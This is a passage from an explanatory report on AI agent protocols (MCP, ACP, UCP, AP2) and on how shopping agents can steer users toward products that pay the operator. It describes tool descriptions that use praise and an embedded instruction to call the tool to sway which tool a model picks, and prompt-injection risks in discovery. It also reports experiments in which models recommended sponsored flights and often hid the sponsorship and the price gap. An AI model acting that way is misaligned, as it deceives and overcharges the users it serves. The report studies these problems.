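  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
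    "properties": {
      "size": { "type": "string" },
      "max_price": { "type": "number" }
    },
    "required": ["size"]
  }
}
```

The model would then call it with `{"size": "9", "max_price": 150}`. The shop wrote the whole description, including the `max_price` input. If the model fills that in, the shop learns the user's limit before quoting a price. An honest shop uses it to leave out shoes over $150, but another might raise its $124 pair to $149. A careful agent could leave `max_price` empty and filter the results itself, unless the shop made that input required.

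A shop that runs a server learns fairly little about the user's conversation with the agent. One of the principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) is that servers receive only the information they need, while the full conversation stays with the host. If a user mentions a bad knee, the shop finds out only if the model includes it in an input. The server can also respond to a call by asking for more information, such as a username, and the client then repeats the call with the answer.

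The specification recommends that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call. Applications should show which tools the model can use, indicate when it uses one and ask the user to confirm. But MCP leaves the design to the operator, who might ask before every search or only before a payment. If the prompts are frequent, somebody who has approved twenty harmless searches will probably approve the next one without reading it. And a prompt to approve a search at the $139 shop doesn't mention the $124 shop that the model passed over.

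### Directories, registries and the order of the list

Operators of hosted agents such as Claude and ChatGPT offer directories of approved services. Anthropic calls the services in Claude's directory connectors, and a company's administrator can set them up for the whole staff, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Registries such as Smithery and mcp.so are open catalogues where providers list their tools. MCP's rules for tools don't cover how a directory or registry should rank its entries, or whether it may charge for a higher position.

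Tool protocols cover the order of tools within a single server's list, which should stay the same from one request to the next. This saves money because a model can reuse its earlier processing of unchanged text. But when a host combines the lists of several shops, the host decides which shop comes first. If there are too many tools for the model to read, the host can also remove some beforehand, and the model gets no information about the ones removed.

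An operator's control over its agent's directory resembles Apple's control over apps. But a shop that one operator rejects can offer the same server to every other agent that supports MCP, whereas a developer whom Apple rejects has to rebuild the app for another kind of phone. Any power a very popular agent still had over the shops in its directory would come from its number of users, and its operator could exclude a shop just as easily under any other protocol.

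### How descriptions change the model's choice

Researchers noticed early that providers could get their tools called more often by rewording the descriptions. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 258 test requests that each came with one suitable tool. For each request, the researchers added an identical tool with an edited description and tested the pair in both orders. One edit added a claim that the tool was "the most effective function for this purpose" and an instruction to call it whenever possible. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then used the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. The small open model Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar gap, 66.9% against 8.5%.

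When a tool's description said it was "actively maintained", GPT-4.1 used it 79.7% of the time, against 18.6% for the original. Mentioning a company such as Google or a person such as Bill Gates helped less. It raised GPT-4.1's use of the tool by 9–44% but hardly affected Qwen's. With a combination of edits, both models used the tool more than 11 times as often as the original.

Providers can gain or lose calls without trying to influence which tools models pick. *BiasBusters* (2025) reported that models picked some tools up to ten times as often as others with the same function. If providers are paid per call, one whose wording happens to suit the models could earn up to ten times as much as a competitor with an equivalent tool.

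*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested the effects of empty praise and useful information separately. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, had to call exactly one of two tools whose descriptions differed only in the part being tested. Combining four kinds of praise, such as "world-class" and "popular", raised a tool's share of calls by about 43 percentage points in both models. With nano, a single superlative raised the share by 31 points, and a checkable fact about the tool raised it by 28. Each provider therefore gains by adding praise whatever its competitors do, but the advantage disappears once they all add it.

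Neither model ever picked a tool that covered the wrong region or language, even when it was praised, but both did worse with numbers. When one tool's limit was too small for the task, praise raised nano's choice of that tool from 16% to 51%, and mini's from 0% to 21%. For a 300 MB file, nano picked a tool with a 5 MB limit half the time without praise and 80% of the time with it. Listing the limits in separate fields, with no sales text, raised nano's correct choices from 49% to 88%. MCP has no standard fields for a tool's limits, so providers usually put them in the free-text description.

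Li and colleagues ran the newest of these experiments in August and September 2026 on five models from five companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They changed one part of a tool's listing at a time and found that the input schema mattered most. When the models chose between two versions of an email tool, the version with the input `to` renamed `recipient_id` got between 1% and 10% of calls, instead of the expected half. Renaming it `receiver` gave that version 35–51%. The models probably took `recipient_id` to mean an account number. The disadvantage disappeared when both versions explained the input in the same words.

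The models chose well when the tools really differed. When the user asked to send a copy to someone else and only one tool had a field for that, all five models chose that tool every time, even when it was listed second. Wording and order matter most when the tools look equally suitable.

Two shops with the same shoe look equally suitable at this stage. They differ in price, but the price is normally in the search results rather than the description, so an agent that searches only one shop doesn't get the other's price. With identical listings, Wang's two main models called the first tool about 86 times in 100, which is 72 percentage points more often than the second. If the $139 shop came first and the agent handled 1,000 purchases this way, the operator would earn about $3,600 in commission rather than the $2,100 from an even split, and its users would overpay by $12,900.

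Wang's and Li's tests left out the strongest models available this autumn, which may well be harder to sway, and Li and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could. Wang's figures are provisional until independent raters have checked the praise phrases for hidden information. The preference for the first place isn't universal, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second in a less controlled experiment by Wang. The tests also didn't let agents search both shops and compare, as a good shopping agent would. But searching more shops takes time and computing power, and the operator decides how much of both its agent may use.

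### What MCP requires, recommends and leaves out

Internet specifications distinguish between what software "must" do and what it "should" do, where "should" allows exceptions. The table applies this distinction to the parts of MCP that affect a user most.

| Matter | July 2026 specification |
|---|---|
| The server checks inputs and controls access | Required |
| The client distrusts a provider's labels on its own tools, unless it trusts the server | Required |
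| The client signs in and gets permission for restricted tools | Optional, with detailed rules for those who support it |
| A person can refuse a tool call | Recommended |
| The user sees the inputs before they leave | Recommended |
| The client keeps a log of calls for audit | Recommended |
| The provider uses data only for a stated purpose | No field in the tool definition |
| The provider discloses payments to the operator | No field in the tool definition |
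| The operator or provider accepts a duty to the user | No field in the tool definition |

Even a "must" binds only companies that choose to follow the specification, as Bucknall and colleagues note.

When a server requires permission, it uses OAuth, a common system that gives software limited access to an account without the user's password. The user signs in and approves the access, and the agent receives a token that works only for that server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) recommends asking for no more access than a task needs. For example, a token with the scope `files:read` lets an agent read the user's files but not change them. Like phone permissions, scopes don't limit what the recipient does with the information afterwards. MCP doesn't prevent a shop that receives an address for a delivery from also using it for advertising.

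The Stanford policy brief's view that agent protocols have no rules on consent is too sweeping, at least for one version of MCP. *MCP What are Security and Trust & Safety principles in specification?*, a blog post from January 2025, reproduces that version's general principles, under which hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before exposing user data to servers". But an ordinary tool call has no field that records consent, so the shop receives the same message whether the user approved the call or never saw it.

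The recommended log would help afterwards, but the operator keeps it. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) examined the previous version of MCP and found no log that would show whether someone had altered it later. An auditor would have to trust the records of the company under investigation, which may well be accurate but can't be checked through the protocol.

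### Should a connection protocol stay minimal?

MCP's designers left things out on purpose because they wanted servers to be "extremely easy to build" and the protocol's core to contain only the minimum. A weather service has no commission to declare, so its developer would rightly resent a compulsory field for one. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, regard MCP as a necessary layer for connecting systems and expect the host to handle approval and auditing. Kang and Diponegoro, who sought ways for groups of agents to govern themselves, also assign payment and incentives to a different layer.

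There is a good technical argument for this division. In an official blog post on tool labels, Model Context Protocol (2026) noted that users often combine tools from several servers, so the risk depends on the whole session. For example, one tool may read private email and another may send messages, each fairly harmless alone. The host can detect that combination, while the individual servers can't.

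For security, leaving the decision to the host is reasonable because an operator also suffers when thieves steal its users' data, but it still carries risks. Townsend reports in *SecurityWeek* that, according to the security company Akamai, the July version moves many security decisions from the protocol to server developers and platform operators. Akamai sells protection against such risks, but the flaws in MCP's first registration method had already shown that many developers handle security badly when the specification leaves it to them.

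Steering is different because the next layer up is the operator's own software. If MCP leaves the recording of commissions to the host, the company that earns $4.17 on the more expensive shoes also decides whether to record it. A law or an independent auditor could add another layer, but both would need information from the operator. If ten operators recorded commissions in ten formats, or not at all, comparing their agents would be slow and expensive.

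An optional extension could provide a common format without burdening the weather service. The July release introduced a formal system for extensions. In its announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026) named extensions for long-running tasks, interactive displays and central control of access for companies, so businesses that buy agents for their staff already have an extension that suits them. The announcement named none for commissions or limits on data use. Proposals for labels on trust and sensitive data were still drafts in April, according to a Model Context Protocol working page.

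It is not too late to add things like a field for commissions. The July version of MCP, released 20 months after the first, made changes that broke existing software. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also lists the old registration method as deprecated, meaning that new software should not adopt it, and schedules it for removal after at least a year's notice. These changes are faster than most repairs to the internet's protocols. However, companies had asked for many of them because they made servers cheaper and more reliable to run, which a field for commissions would not do.

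The case for a minimal protocol is therefore a convincing argument against requiring fields for every tool, but a weaker one against allowing an optional field in a standard format. P3P showed that such a field achieves little if companies can fill it with nonsense. Global Privacy Control worked better once California's rules gave it legal force, which regulators could do only because browsers already had a standard signal to send.

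### Changing agents and keeping one's history

A shared protocol can also weaken an operator's hold over its users. Isobel Moure, Tim O'Reilly and Ilan Strauss argue this in *Open Protocols Can Prevent AI Monopolies* (2025), with MCP as their main example. If 1,000 shops each had to build a separate connection to ten agents, they would need 10,000 connections, and most shops would probably build only for the largest agents. With a shared protocol, each shop and each agent adds support once, for a total of 1,010 implementations. A small operator can then offer the same shops as a large one, and users who switch operators can reconnect the services they already use.

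Adoption so far supports this part of the argument. OpenAI began to support MCP, its competitor's protocol, in March 2025, four months after its release. By July 2026, MCP's main software kits had nearly half a billion downloads a month. Downloads are a poor measure of users, since automated systems account for many of them, but a shop that builds an MCP server today can reach agents from several competing companies.

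Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss acknowledge that the argument depends on what the new agent can find out about the user. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives an agent access only to what a service chooses to offer. A shop might provide a tool for looking up past orders, and a mail service might let the agent search old messages. But the previous agent's operator keeps that agent's memory and conversations. MCP's designers kept the full history with the host to protect users from tool servers that might read it, and this also keeps it from a competing agent.

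This hardly matters for running shoes, because a user can type in a size and a budget in a minute. But an agent that handles someone's travel and bills may have learned which airline the user avoids and which invoices usually contain mistakes, and the user may not remember telling it. MCP doesn't require the old operator to hand this information over, so portable memory would need a separate agreement or law. A user could ask the old agent for a summary and paste it into the new one, but the old operator controls what its agent remembers and how much of that goes into the summary.

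## Checkout and payment protocols: what they verify and what they leave out

An agent that has found running shoes through its tools still has to order and pay for them. Suppose the user sets the usual limit of $150, and the agent finds three pairs that would suit the user equally well. The shops pay the agent's operator different commissions:

| Pair | Price | Commission rate | Operator earns |
|---|---|---|---|
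| A | $99 | None | $0 |
| B | $120 | 2% | $2.40 |
| C | $149 | 10% | $14.90 |

A loyal agent would buy pair A. If the agent buys pair C, the user pays $50 more than necessary so that the operator can earn $14.90. Checkout and payment protocols can prove who sold the shoes, what they cost and how much the user had agreed to spend, but they don't record that the agent passed over pair A.

### Ordering through ACP

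OpenAI and Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in September 2025, and Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* now lists Meta as a third creator. The website of the Agentic Commerce Protocol describes how a purchase works:

1. The agent opens a checkout session with the items the user wants.
2. The shop returns the whole cart, with prices, totals and delivery options. It does this after every request, so the agent never has to guess the total.
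3. The agent adds details such as the delivery address, and the shop updates the cart.
4. The agent completes the session by sending a payment token. The shop charges the token through its own payment firm and creates the order.

The shop remains the merchant of record and decides which agents to accept. The token stands in for the card number and works only at one merchant, up to a set amount. A thief who copied the token for pair C could not spend it at another shop, and the shop could not use it to charge $300. These limits protect the user's card, but they don't ensure that the agent buys the pair the user would choose, since it can get a token for pair C as easily as for pair A.

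ACP's first big use was Instant Checkout, the feature for buying inside ChatGPT. At its launch, OpenAI expected more than a million Shopify merchants to follow the first Etsy sellers. Only about a dozen did, according to the payments company Eco, and OpenAI retired the feature in March 2026. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (2026) put the buy button's conversion rate (the share of shoppers who go on to buy) below 1%, against an industry average of 3–4%. OpenAI explained that the feature "did not offer the level of flexibility that we aspire to provide", according to Claw Times.

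ChatGPT users can now browse products, compare them side by side, and pay at the retailer's own checkout. The Keyword reported that seven large retailers, including Target and Best Buy, were using the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) for this. The protocol has lost ground as a way to pay. In October, Lumar's *ACP* found no shop or platform publishing the file that would tell agents it supports the protocol, although the file's format is still only a proposal.

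OpenAI gave up the payment step, but ChatGPT still decides which products to show and in what order. An agent that favoured pair C would steer the user towards it at that stage, before checkout, so the change has a limited effect on steering.

### Ordering through UCP

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) also began with checkout. Slides by Handa (2026) show how it has since expanded towards the earlier step of choosing a product. The January release covered checkout, payment and orders. The April release added catalogues, carts and account linking, and the August release added loyalty programmes and local delivery or pickup.

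A shop that supports UCP publishes a profile at a fixed address on its website. The agent's software includes a link to its own profile in every request, and the shop works out which features both sides support. UCP does not require prior registration, though a shop may still ask for it. So far this openness has had little effect for some shops. Salesforce's *Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) Integration*, the instructions for shops that run on its software, identifies Google as the first live platform.

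The agent can then search the catalogue, fill a cart and open a checkout. The shop marks the checkout as incomplete until it has everything it needs. If the agent can't provide something, such as the user's choice of delivery slot, the shop sends the user to its website. As in ACP, the shop remains the merchant of record.

UCP's *Checkout Capability* normally requires the agent to hand over to the user before the purchase. The user then reviews and places the order on a screen run by ordinary, predictable software instead of a language model. The screen shows the shop's real figures, so the user can catch a misread size or a made-up discount before paying. But it shows the order for pair C, and nothing requires it to show pair A as well.

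Under UCP, a shop can mark a notice, such as an allergy warning, as a "disclosure". The agent's software must then display it next to the item, and must not hide it or let the user dismiss it. Software that can't do this must send the user to the shop's website. The checkout rules don't require the operator to show what it earns from the sale.

### Fields for commissions, referrals and consent

Both protocols have a standard place for information that helps companies work out who gets credit for a sale, but neither has one for telling the buyer about a commission.

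| Matter | ACP | UCP |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, shown to the buyer | Not among its building blocks | No field in the checkout format |
| Referral | Optional field for affiliate tracking | Optional field for campaigns and clicks |
| Upselling | Not among its building blocks | No field in the checkout format, but on the roadmap in January 2026 |
| Buyer's consent | Permission to act on the buyer's behalf with a shop | Optional extension |

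When someone clicks an advertisement in a browser, the link usually contains codes for the campaign and the click, so the shop knows which ad brought the customer. An agent that orders directly from a shop's server leaves no such link. A request in the Agentic Commerce Protocol can therefore name an affiliate tracking service, such as impact.com. UCP has a field called `attribution`, which might look like this:

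```json
{
  "attribution": {
    "campaign_source": "google",
    "campaign_name": "spring_2026",
    "gclid": "EAIaIQobChMI..."
  }
}
```

The last line is Google's identifier for a click on an ad. The operator sends these codes with a search, cart or checkout, and the shop keeps a copy with the order. Both companies can then tell where the sale came from and settle any payment between them, and they don't have to tell the user. UCP does include one protection for buyers. The shop must not change its response based on whether the field is present, so a shop that follows this rule can't quote a higher price just because an order arrives with a referral code.

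The UCP technical council added the field to its working draft on 5 May 2026. Fisher describes two competing designs in *The UCP Technical Council Just Shipped Attribution into Core*. James Andersen of Meta proposed an extension with a standard vocabulary, which shops and agents would have to agree to use. Ilya Grigorik of Shopify proposed an open list to which each company could add its own codes. The council chose the open list because advertising codes change often and differ between companies. Andersen supported the decision.

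That reasoning would not apply to commissions, because a commission has a payer, a recipient and an amount, and a new advertising platform is unlikely to change that. An operator could already add an entry for its commission to the open list, but the entry would go to the shop, which already knows what commission it pays.

UCP has an optional extension that passes the buyer's consent choices to the shop. According to Search Engine Journal's *UCP Releases Spec Update With Schema Changes*, the August release replaced the extension's fixed fields with a flexible map. This lets companies record new kinds of consent without waiting for a new version, but it may make operators harder to compare if each uses its own entries.

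### The dispute over upselling

Google announced UCP on 11 January 2026 with a public roadmap that included "cross-sell and upsell modules". Cross-selling means offering something to go with a purchase, such as socks with shoes, and upselling means offering a more expensive version. Lindsay Owens, who heads the consumer economics group Groundwork Collaborative, attacked the plan in a post on X that had nearly 400,000 views, describing it as analysing people's chats and using them "to overcharge you".

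Google called a consumer watchdog's warning about its shopping protocol inaccurate, saying that merchants may not show higher prices on Google than on their own websites (TechCrunch, *A consumer watchdog issued a warning about Google's AI agent shopping protocol*). It also said that upselling means showing premium options. Google said its Direct Offers pilot could only lower prices or add perks such as free shipping (Search Engine Journal, *Google: AI Mode Checkout Can't Raise Prices*). A spokesperson said Google's Business Agent could not change a retailer's prices based on an individual's data (Storyboard18, *Google's AI shopping push sparks consumer backlash over fears of 'surveillance pricing'*, 2026).

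In February, US Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, with concerns that Google and its partners could use sensitive data to make people spend more. According to Android Authority, she asked what information retailers would receive, whether Google would favour its partners over their competitors, and whether it would tell users when a suggestion was based on upselling goals or advertising incentives.

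Owens's accusation about prices goes beyond what the specification contains. UCP lets shops set their own prices, and its checkout format has no field for charging a particular user more. However, the ban Google cited is a condition for selling through Google, not a rule of UCP, so another operator could use the protocol without imposing the ban.

Owens had a better case on chat data. UCP's draft of July 2026 includes an optional field called `intent`, which lets the agent send the shop background to the request, such as "looking for a gift under $50", one of the specification's examples. Shops may use this background for recommendations and personalisation. An agent that sent "running shoes under $150" would reveal the most the user was willing to pay, much like the `max_price` input in a tool search. The specification recommends that the background not identify the user, but a shop could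 still use the price limit to recommend a $149 pair without knowing who the user is.

Google's reply also doesn't address the more likely problem, which is an agent choosing a product for its commission. Pair C costs $149 on the shop's own website too, so nobody has raised a price and the shop has complied with Google's ban. The user still spends $50 too much if the agent picks that pair for its commission. Warren's question about telling users is closer to this problem, but UCP leaves that decision to the operator.

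Upselling is fairly harmless when the user can see the offer and decline it. In AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a shop may send offers and "up-sell information" when the user is present, and the agent should pass these on. But AP2 also lets agents buy after the user has left, and then the agent decides alone whether an upgrade is worth the money.

### How AP2 proves what a user authorised

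Payment systems are usually designed for purchases that a person makes directly. When an agent pays instead, a shop can't easily tell whether the user wanted the purchase, the model made a mistake or somebody manipulated it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses this with mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorised. In April 2026, Google released version 0.2 and gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for secure sign-in.

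AP2's designers assumed that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so the protocol treats every language model as a potential attacker. Ordinary code therefore has to do all the checking. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work among five roles:

| Role | Job in the shoe purchase | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds the shoes, prepares the mandates and places the order | The operator |
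| Trusted surface | Shows the user the mandates and obtains approval | The operator's app, a wallet or a browser |
| Credential provider | Checks the payment mandate and releases a payment token | A digital wallet, the operator or the shop |
| Merchant | Sets the price, signs the checkout and checks the order | The shop |
| Merchant payment processor | Checks and processes the payment | A payment firm or the shop |

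AP2 requires that the trusted surface, where the user gives approval, not rely on a language model, so that a deceived agent cannot alter what the user sees there. But one company may hold several of the five roles. An operator could run the agent, the trusted surface and the wallet, and a retailer with its own agent could hold all five roles. The company would then be carrying out AP2's required checks on itself.

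Every purchase involves two mandates. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop. The payment mandate covers the amount, the recipient and the card, and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Because the two are separate, the credential provider doesn't have to learn what the user bought. A hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the original text, links the two mandates.

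If the user is present, the agent gets a final checkout from the shop listing the exact shoes and price. The user reviews this on the trusted surface and approves both mandates. In AP2's terminology, these mandates are closed because they apply to one particular purchase.

If the user wants to leave before the agent has found a purchase, they approve open mandates, which set limits on what it can buy. Each open mandate includes the agent's key so that no other program can use the mandate, which should expire as soon as the task allows. Once the agent has found an offer, it signs the closed mandates itself and presents them with the open ones. A shop that is unsure whether the offer meets the user's wishes can refuse and bring the user back to confirm.

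AP2 calls the limits constraints. For the checkout, they can restrict which shops the agent uses and which items it buys. For the payment, they can restrict:

- the amount, the currency and the date
- who may receive the money, and from which card or account
- which company may start a bank payment
- how often the agent may pay, and how much it may spend in total

The payment mandate can also refer to one open checkout mandate, so that an agent with permission to buy shoes can't use that permission to buy something else.

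At the end, the shop and the payment processor each issue a signed receipt that records whether the purchase succeeded, when, and which mandate it belongs to. The agent must wait for a rejection before it tries the same open mandate on another order, because otherwise it might buy two pairs.

A mandate can carry either the user's signature or the operator's. In the first version, a wallet or similar app signs with a credential that an outside company has issued to the user. In the second, the operator shows the mandate in its app and signs with its own key after the user approves. The second version is simpler because the user needs no credential beforehand, but the proof that the user agreed then comes from the operator, which the shop has to trust.

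AP2 does not cover how the agent decides what to put in a mandate. AP2 has no standard constraint for "running shoes", so to limit the purchase to them, the agent has to list the acceptable item numbers. The agent therefore does much of the selecting before the user approves anything.

### Related ways to authorise and pay

Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, takes a similar approach to AP2. It links the user's identity, the user's instructions and the agent's purchase in one signed record, so a shop or bank can check whether they match.

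x402, Coinbase's protocol for small digital purchases, is much simpler. It works much like Raggett's 1994 plan for status code 402: the server states a price, and the agent repeats its request with a signed payment, usually in a digital currency tied to the dollar. An agent might use it to pay a few cents for a set of shoe reviews, and one of AP2's sample programs combines it with mandates for users who are absent. On its own, x402 can show that the agent paid the price but not that the user wanted the purchase.

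Companies must be able to replace the signature schemes in these protocols, because any scheme may turn out to have a weakness. AP2 and UCP label signatures or keys with the algorithm they use, which makes replacement possible, but every company that checks the signatures would have to support the new algorithm.

### A purchase that passes every check

Suppose the user asks for running shoes for up to $150 and then leaves. The agent finds the three pairs from the start of this section and prepares open mandates. In simplified form, the two main constraints are:

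```json
[
  {
    "type": "checkout.line_items",
    "items": [{
      "id": "running-shoes",
      "acceptable_items": [
        { "id": "pair-a", "title": "Running shoe A" },
        { "id": "pair-b", "title": "Running shoe B" },
        { "id": "pair-c", "title": "Running shoe C" }
      ],
      "quantity": 1
    }]
  },
  {
    "type": "payment.amount_range",
    "currency": "USD",
    "max": 15000
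  }
]
```

AP2 amounts are in cents, so 15000 means $150. The mandates also list the three shops and the user's card. The standard format for an acceptable item has a number and a title but no price, so the user approves three names and a maximum, and may not find out that one pair costs only $99.

The agent then orders pair C. The other companies check the order as follows:

| Who checks | Question | Answer for pair C |
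|---|---|---|
| Shop | Do the signatures connect this order to the user's mandate? | Yes |
| Shop | Is the shop on the user's list? | Yes |
| Shop | Does the order contain one acceptable pair? | Yes |
| Shop | Does the mandate match the checkout that the shop signed? | Yes |
| Credential provider and card network | Are the signatures on the payment mandates valid? | Yes |
| Credential provider and card network | Is the amount within the limit? | Yes, $149 is below $150 |
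| Credential provider and card network | May this shop receive money from this card? | Yes |
| Payment processor | Does the payment token belong to this checkout? | Yes |
| Whoever settles a dispute | Do the mandates, checkout and receipts match? | Yes |

Every answer is correct, but the user has overpaid by $50, more than three times what the operator earned. Nobody forged a signature, changed a price or exceeded the limit.

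The result could have been the same if the user had stayed. The trusted surface would have shown pair C at $149, which was within the user's budget, and they might well have approved the purchase without knowing about the $99 pair.

The limit gives the user some protection. AP2 lists a threat called "Manipulated Discovery", in which prompt injection makes the agent choose badly. According to the documentation, this can happen, and the constraints are meant to limit the damage. Here they cap the overpayment at $51, and an attacker couldn't trick the agent into buying a $900 watch. A limit of $100 would have forced the agent to buy pair A, but a user who knew in advance that $100 was enough would have less need for an agent.

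None of the companies in the table could have noticed the problem. To protect privacy, the agent must show each company only the parts of an open mandate that it needs for its check. The shop that sells pair C sees its own name and shoes, but not pairs A and B. The credential provider sees the amount and the recipient. AP2 lets companies define new constraints, but one that required the cheapest suitable pair would not help much. The shop would need its competitors' prices to check it, and would lose the sale if it admitted that another pair was cheaper.

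Card companies have never checked whether their customers could have found the same shoes for less, so it would be unfair to call this a failure of AP2 as a payment protocol. But people who shop for themselves see at least some of the alternatives, whereas here only the operator's software has processed all three.

The mandates could even weaken the user's position in a complaint, because they are good evidence that the user authorised a purchase of up to $150 and accepted pair C. AP2 leaves the rules for settling disputes to others, so a bank or court might still consider the commission, but it would have to learn about the commission from a source other than the mandates.

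### The record that would expose the overpayment

The protocols leave out a record of the offers the agent had when it chose, with the full price of each and the commission the operator would earn. For this purchase, the record would need only three lines: $99 with no commission for pair A, $120 with a $2.40 commission for pair B, and $149 with a $14.90 commission for pair C. Anyone who read it could see that the agent had bought the most expensive pair, which also paid the operator the most.

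One such record would still be weak evidence of steering, since the agent might have chosen that pair for faster delivery or an easier return. But the operator would have to give a reason for the choice, and an auditor could test it. If the agent picked the pair with the highest commission in 900 of 1,000 similar cases, delivery times would be a poor explanation.

The record would also have to be hard to falsify. The agent's software could add a hash of it to the closed mandate, so that the operator could not rewrite it after a complaint. Shops already sign the final checkout under AP2. If they also signed their earlier offers, the operator could not claim falsely that pair A had cost $160. An auditor could check the operator's commission figure against the shop's accounts.

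In this example, the operator could hardly leave pair A out of the record, because the open mandate already lists it as acceptable. But an operator that wanted to hide pair A could have prepared a mandate for pair C alone. To prevent this, the record would have to begin with the agent's search results, before any mandate exists.

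## How agents behave when sellers pay the operator

Operators earn money from agents in four main ways: subscriptions, commissions, advertising and sales through their own shops. Only some of these earn an operator more when its agent buys a $149 pair of shoes instead of a $99 pair.

### Where the money comes from

A subscriber pays the same fee whichever shoes the agent buys. OpenAI's Plus and Pro plans for ChatGPT work this way and carry no advertising. The operator then has no stake in which shop makes the sale, but it still wants to keep costs down, and each extra shop the agent searches uses computing power without bringing in an extra fee.

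Sellers pay a commission only when a sale happens, which is how OpenAI's fee on Instant Checkout purchases worked. Owners of tool servers also earn commissions, usually through affiliate links, which contain a code that credits them with a sale. For *Ads for Agents* (2026), Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues searched 101,363 openly accessible MCP servers for paid content in November and found evidence of it on 579, or 0.57%. Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads they collected were explicitly labeled "sponsored", and about two-thirds of the links hid their destination. The researchers could not test servers that require a login, so the true share of servers with paid content may be higher. These commissions go to the server's owner rather than the agent's operator, so even a loyal operator can pass on a biased list.

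Advertising has grown much faster. Goldman's *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (2026) reported OpenAI's plans in January, two days after Google had said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app. ChatGPT's first ads appeared in February. By the end of August they were bringing in $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That is about a dollar a year per weekly user. ChatGPT had 20,000 advertisers in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. In October it had over 100,000, and its ads reached 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

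A Chinese news report, TMTPost's *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告业务扩展至26个新国家和地区*, says that ChatGPT currently shows ads only on the free plan and the cheaper Go plan. It adds that OpenAI labels the ads, keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers and states that they do not affect those answers. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* says the company is also testing "Sponsored Agents", which let a user who clicks an ad start a conversation with an agent that the advertiser sponsors. Such an agent is more like a shop assistant than a personal shopper, which is reasonable as long as the user knows it.

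Amazon earns money from its own shop and from advertising. Its agent, Alexa for Shopping, uses a user's full shopping history, preferences and audio data to recommend products. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that Amazon can also collect data when the agent buys from a competitor's website. Amazon therefore gains something from a purchase on either site, but it has reasons to keep the user in its own app and to favour its advertisers.

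### How much revenue has to count

A simple model shows when revenue would change an agent's choice. Suppose the agent picks the option with the highest score:

score = u + λr

Here u is the option's value to the user, r is the operator's revenue from it, and λ (lambda) is the weight on revenue. The agent considers only value to the user when λ = 0, and counts a dollar for the operator as much as a dollar for the user when λ = 1.

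If the user values any of the three pairs of shoes at $150, u is $150 minus the price.

| Pair | Price | u | r | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 | Score at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $99 | 51 | 0 | **51** | **51** | **51** | 51 |
| B | $120 | 30 | 2.40 | 30 | 32.40 | 37.20 | 39.60 |
| C | $149 | 1 | 14.90 | 1 | 15.90 | 45.70 | **60.60** |

The agent switches from pair A to pair C when λ exceeds the user's loss divided by the operator's gain (50 ÷ 14.90, or about 3.36). It never picks pair B.

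A weight above 3 is high, so a 10% commission is a fairly weak reason to overcharge someone by $50, but it is a much stronger reason to overcharge them by a little. If pair C cost $104 and still paid 10%, the user would lose $5 and the operator would gain $10.40, so the agent would choose pair C at any λ above 0.48. An operator that puts a modest weight on revenue would therefore cause many small losses, which users are unlikely to notice.

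The source of revenue matters as much as the weight. With a subscription, r is the same for every pair, so λ has no effect on the choice. If the operator sold pair C itself and made $60 on it, the choice would change at λ = 0.83. The operator earns money from ads beside an answer whichever pair the answer recommends, at least if the ads and the answer are really separate. But a user who gets a link to the best offer has less reason to click on an ad, the conflict Brin and Page described in web search.

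Users can't see λ, and an operator doesn't have to write it down. A sentence in the agent's instructions, the model's training or the order of the search results can all have the same effect as a high λ. Users also can't work out λ from one purchase, because an agent with a λ of zero might also buy pair C if it had missed pair A. *OpenAI’s New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, similarly argues that without access to the training, users cannot check whether a company has adjusted the answers to favour a product.

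To measure λ, somebody has to change the commission and leave everything else the same. Researchers can do this in a laboratory.

### Instructions to favour a sponsor

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, which tested 23 models from seven families as flight-booking assistants. The instructions encouraged but did not order the model to favour certain airlines that paid the booking company a commission. The model then recommended either a sponsored flight or one at roughly half the price. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user, and drew the sponsors at random each time so that a model's bias towards a particular airline would not distort the result.

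Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, users who seemed well off got the sponsored recommendation 64% of the time, and users who seemed poor 49%.

In a second test, the user asked to book with a particular airline that had no sponsorship deal. GPT-5.1 still brought up a sponsored alternative in 81–94% of cases, depending on the user and the reasoning setting. The models did not make false claims about the flights. But when they mentioned a sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time on average, and hid the unfavourable price comparison about 21% of the time.

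Wu and colleagues also estimated something close to λ. They varied the commission from 1% to 20% and the user's wealth from $400 to $200,000, and fitted this formula to the recommendations:

log-odds of the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra price ÷ user's wealth) + γ × commission

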